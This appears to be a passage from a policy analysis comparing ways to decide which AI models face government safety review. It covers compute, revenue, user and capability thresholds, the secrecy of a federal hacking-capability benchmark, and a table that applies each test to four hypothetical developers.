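Testing models for dangerous ability has advantages over measuring their training compute. It measures the danger that prompted the order, Mythos Preview's skill at finding vulnerabilities, and it can cover a model that took little compute to train. Better training methods do not make the threshold obsolete. Keeping the test questions secret also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark of dangerous ability a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than President Biden's order.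 That is true in principle, but outsiders cannot check how well the benchmark works.

The main complaint is that developers cannot see where the line is. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the things the public did not know. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Ng's fifth premise was that duties on model building protect incumbents, and this framework may be doing so even without a size threshold.

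De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. She points to export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish which kinds of hacking ability lead to a review without publishing the test.

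Publication would help, but it could not make a capability threshold as predictable as a limit on encryption key length, because developers have to discover what a model can do and can't simply choose it as engineers choose the length of a key. De Mooy's other suggestion, a public screen based on compute or capability, would give earlier notice. She would use compute only to decide which models deserve attention, and would also consider tests, checks on later training, how a model is released and how many people it reaches. A secret capability test may therefore still need to be paired with a public numerical threshold.

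In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers they would assess. This would make the test more trustworthy without making it public, but it would take some extra time.

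Because the order is voluntary, a developer that does not ask for a review will not get one under the framework, and a foreign developer of open-weight models has little reason to ask. American companies may feel they have less choice. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, recounts how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after their release. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreigners, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

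The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The episode does show how much pressure the government can apply. But the Commerce Department used its export powers, which don't depend on the framework, so publishing the threshold would not by itself have prevented the order to Anthropic.

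Hacking is also the only ability mentioned in the order. The order would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but could not break into a computer. Such a model would also fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Four developers compared

The table applies each test to four imaginary developers:

- A large laboratory has used 5 × 10²⁶ operations on one model. It has $20 billion in yearly revenue, spends $30 billion on AI research and has 500 million users.
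- A start-up has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a model nearly as capable as the laboratory's. It has $10 million in revenue, spends $200 million on research and has 50,000 users.
- A biology company has used 10²² operations on a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. It has no revenue, spends $20 million on research and has 2,000 users.
- A chatbot company has used 10²⁴ operations on a weak model. It has $100 million in revenue, spends $30 million on research and has 100 million users.

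The first two models are good enough at hacking and biology to be dangerous. The threshold in the second row is the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, but applied to users worldwide.

| Test | Large laboratory | Start-up with one large run | Small biological model | Popular, weak chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| At least 45 million users | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
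| At least $500 million revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 (operations, then revenue) | All duties | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| More than $1 billion AI research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| High-risk use, such as medicine or hiring | Those uses only | Those uses only | Probably not covered | Those uses only |
| Training on genes of dangerous viruses | Depends on its data | Depends on its data | Covered | Not covered |
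| Tests of hacking and biology | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| June 2026 order (hacking only) | Probably covered, if it takes part | Probably covered, if it takes part | Not covered | Not covered |

The capability tests sort these developers best, but the example assumes that the tests work and that somebody runs them on the small biological model. Without another reason to suspect that model, a regulator might never examine it. Drawing the line by revenue or by research spending gives the same results, and either way the start-up avoids duties although its model is nearly as dangerous as the laboratory's. Only the tests of users and use cover the chatbot. Its likely harms, such as bad advice repeated to millions of people, are mostly not the catastrophes that the state laws address.

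Legislators can combine tests, and how they combine them matters as much as which tests they choose. Suppose one test catches 70% of dangerous models, another catches 50%, and each also covers 5% of harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent, a law that applies to models meeting both tests would catch 35% of the dangerous models and cover 0.25% of the harmless ones. A law that applies to models meeting at least one would catch 85% of the dangerous models and almost 10% of the harmless ones. The differences would usually be smaller in practice because real tests overlap. Companies with large revenues, for instance, also tend to train large models.

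California's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, which keeps the burden low but lets more dangerous models escape the rules. The EU comes closer to requiring only one of two conditions, because a model can pass 10²⁵ FLOP or the Commission can designate it. In deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider the size of the data set, the energy used in training, test results and the number of users, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria don't cover. A dangerous general-purpose model is less likely to escape this kind of law, but a developer below the compute threshold cannot be sure of staying outside the rules.
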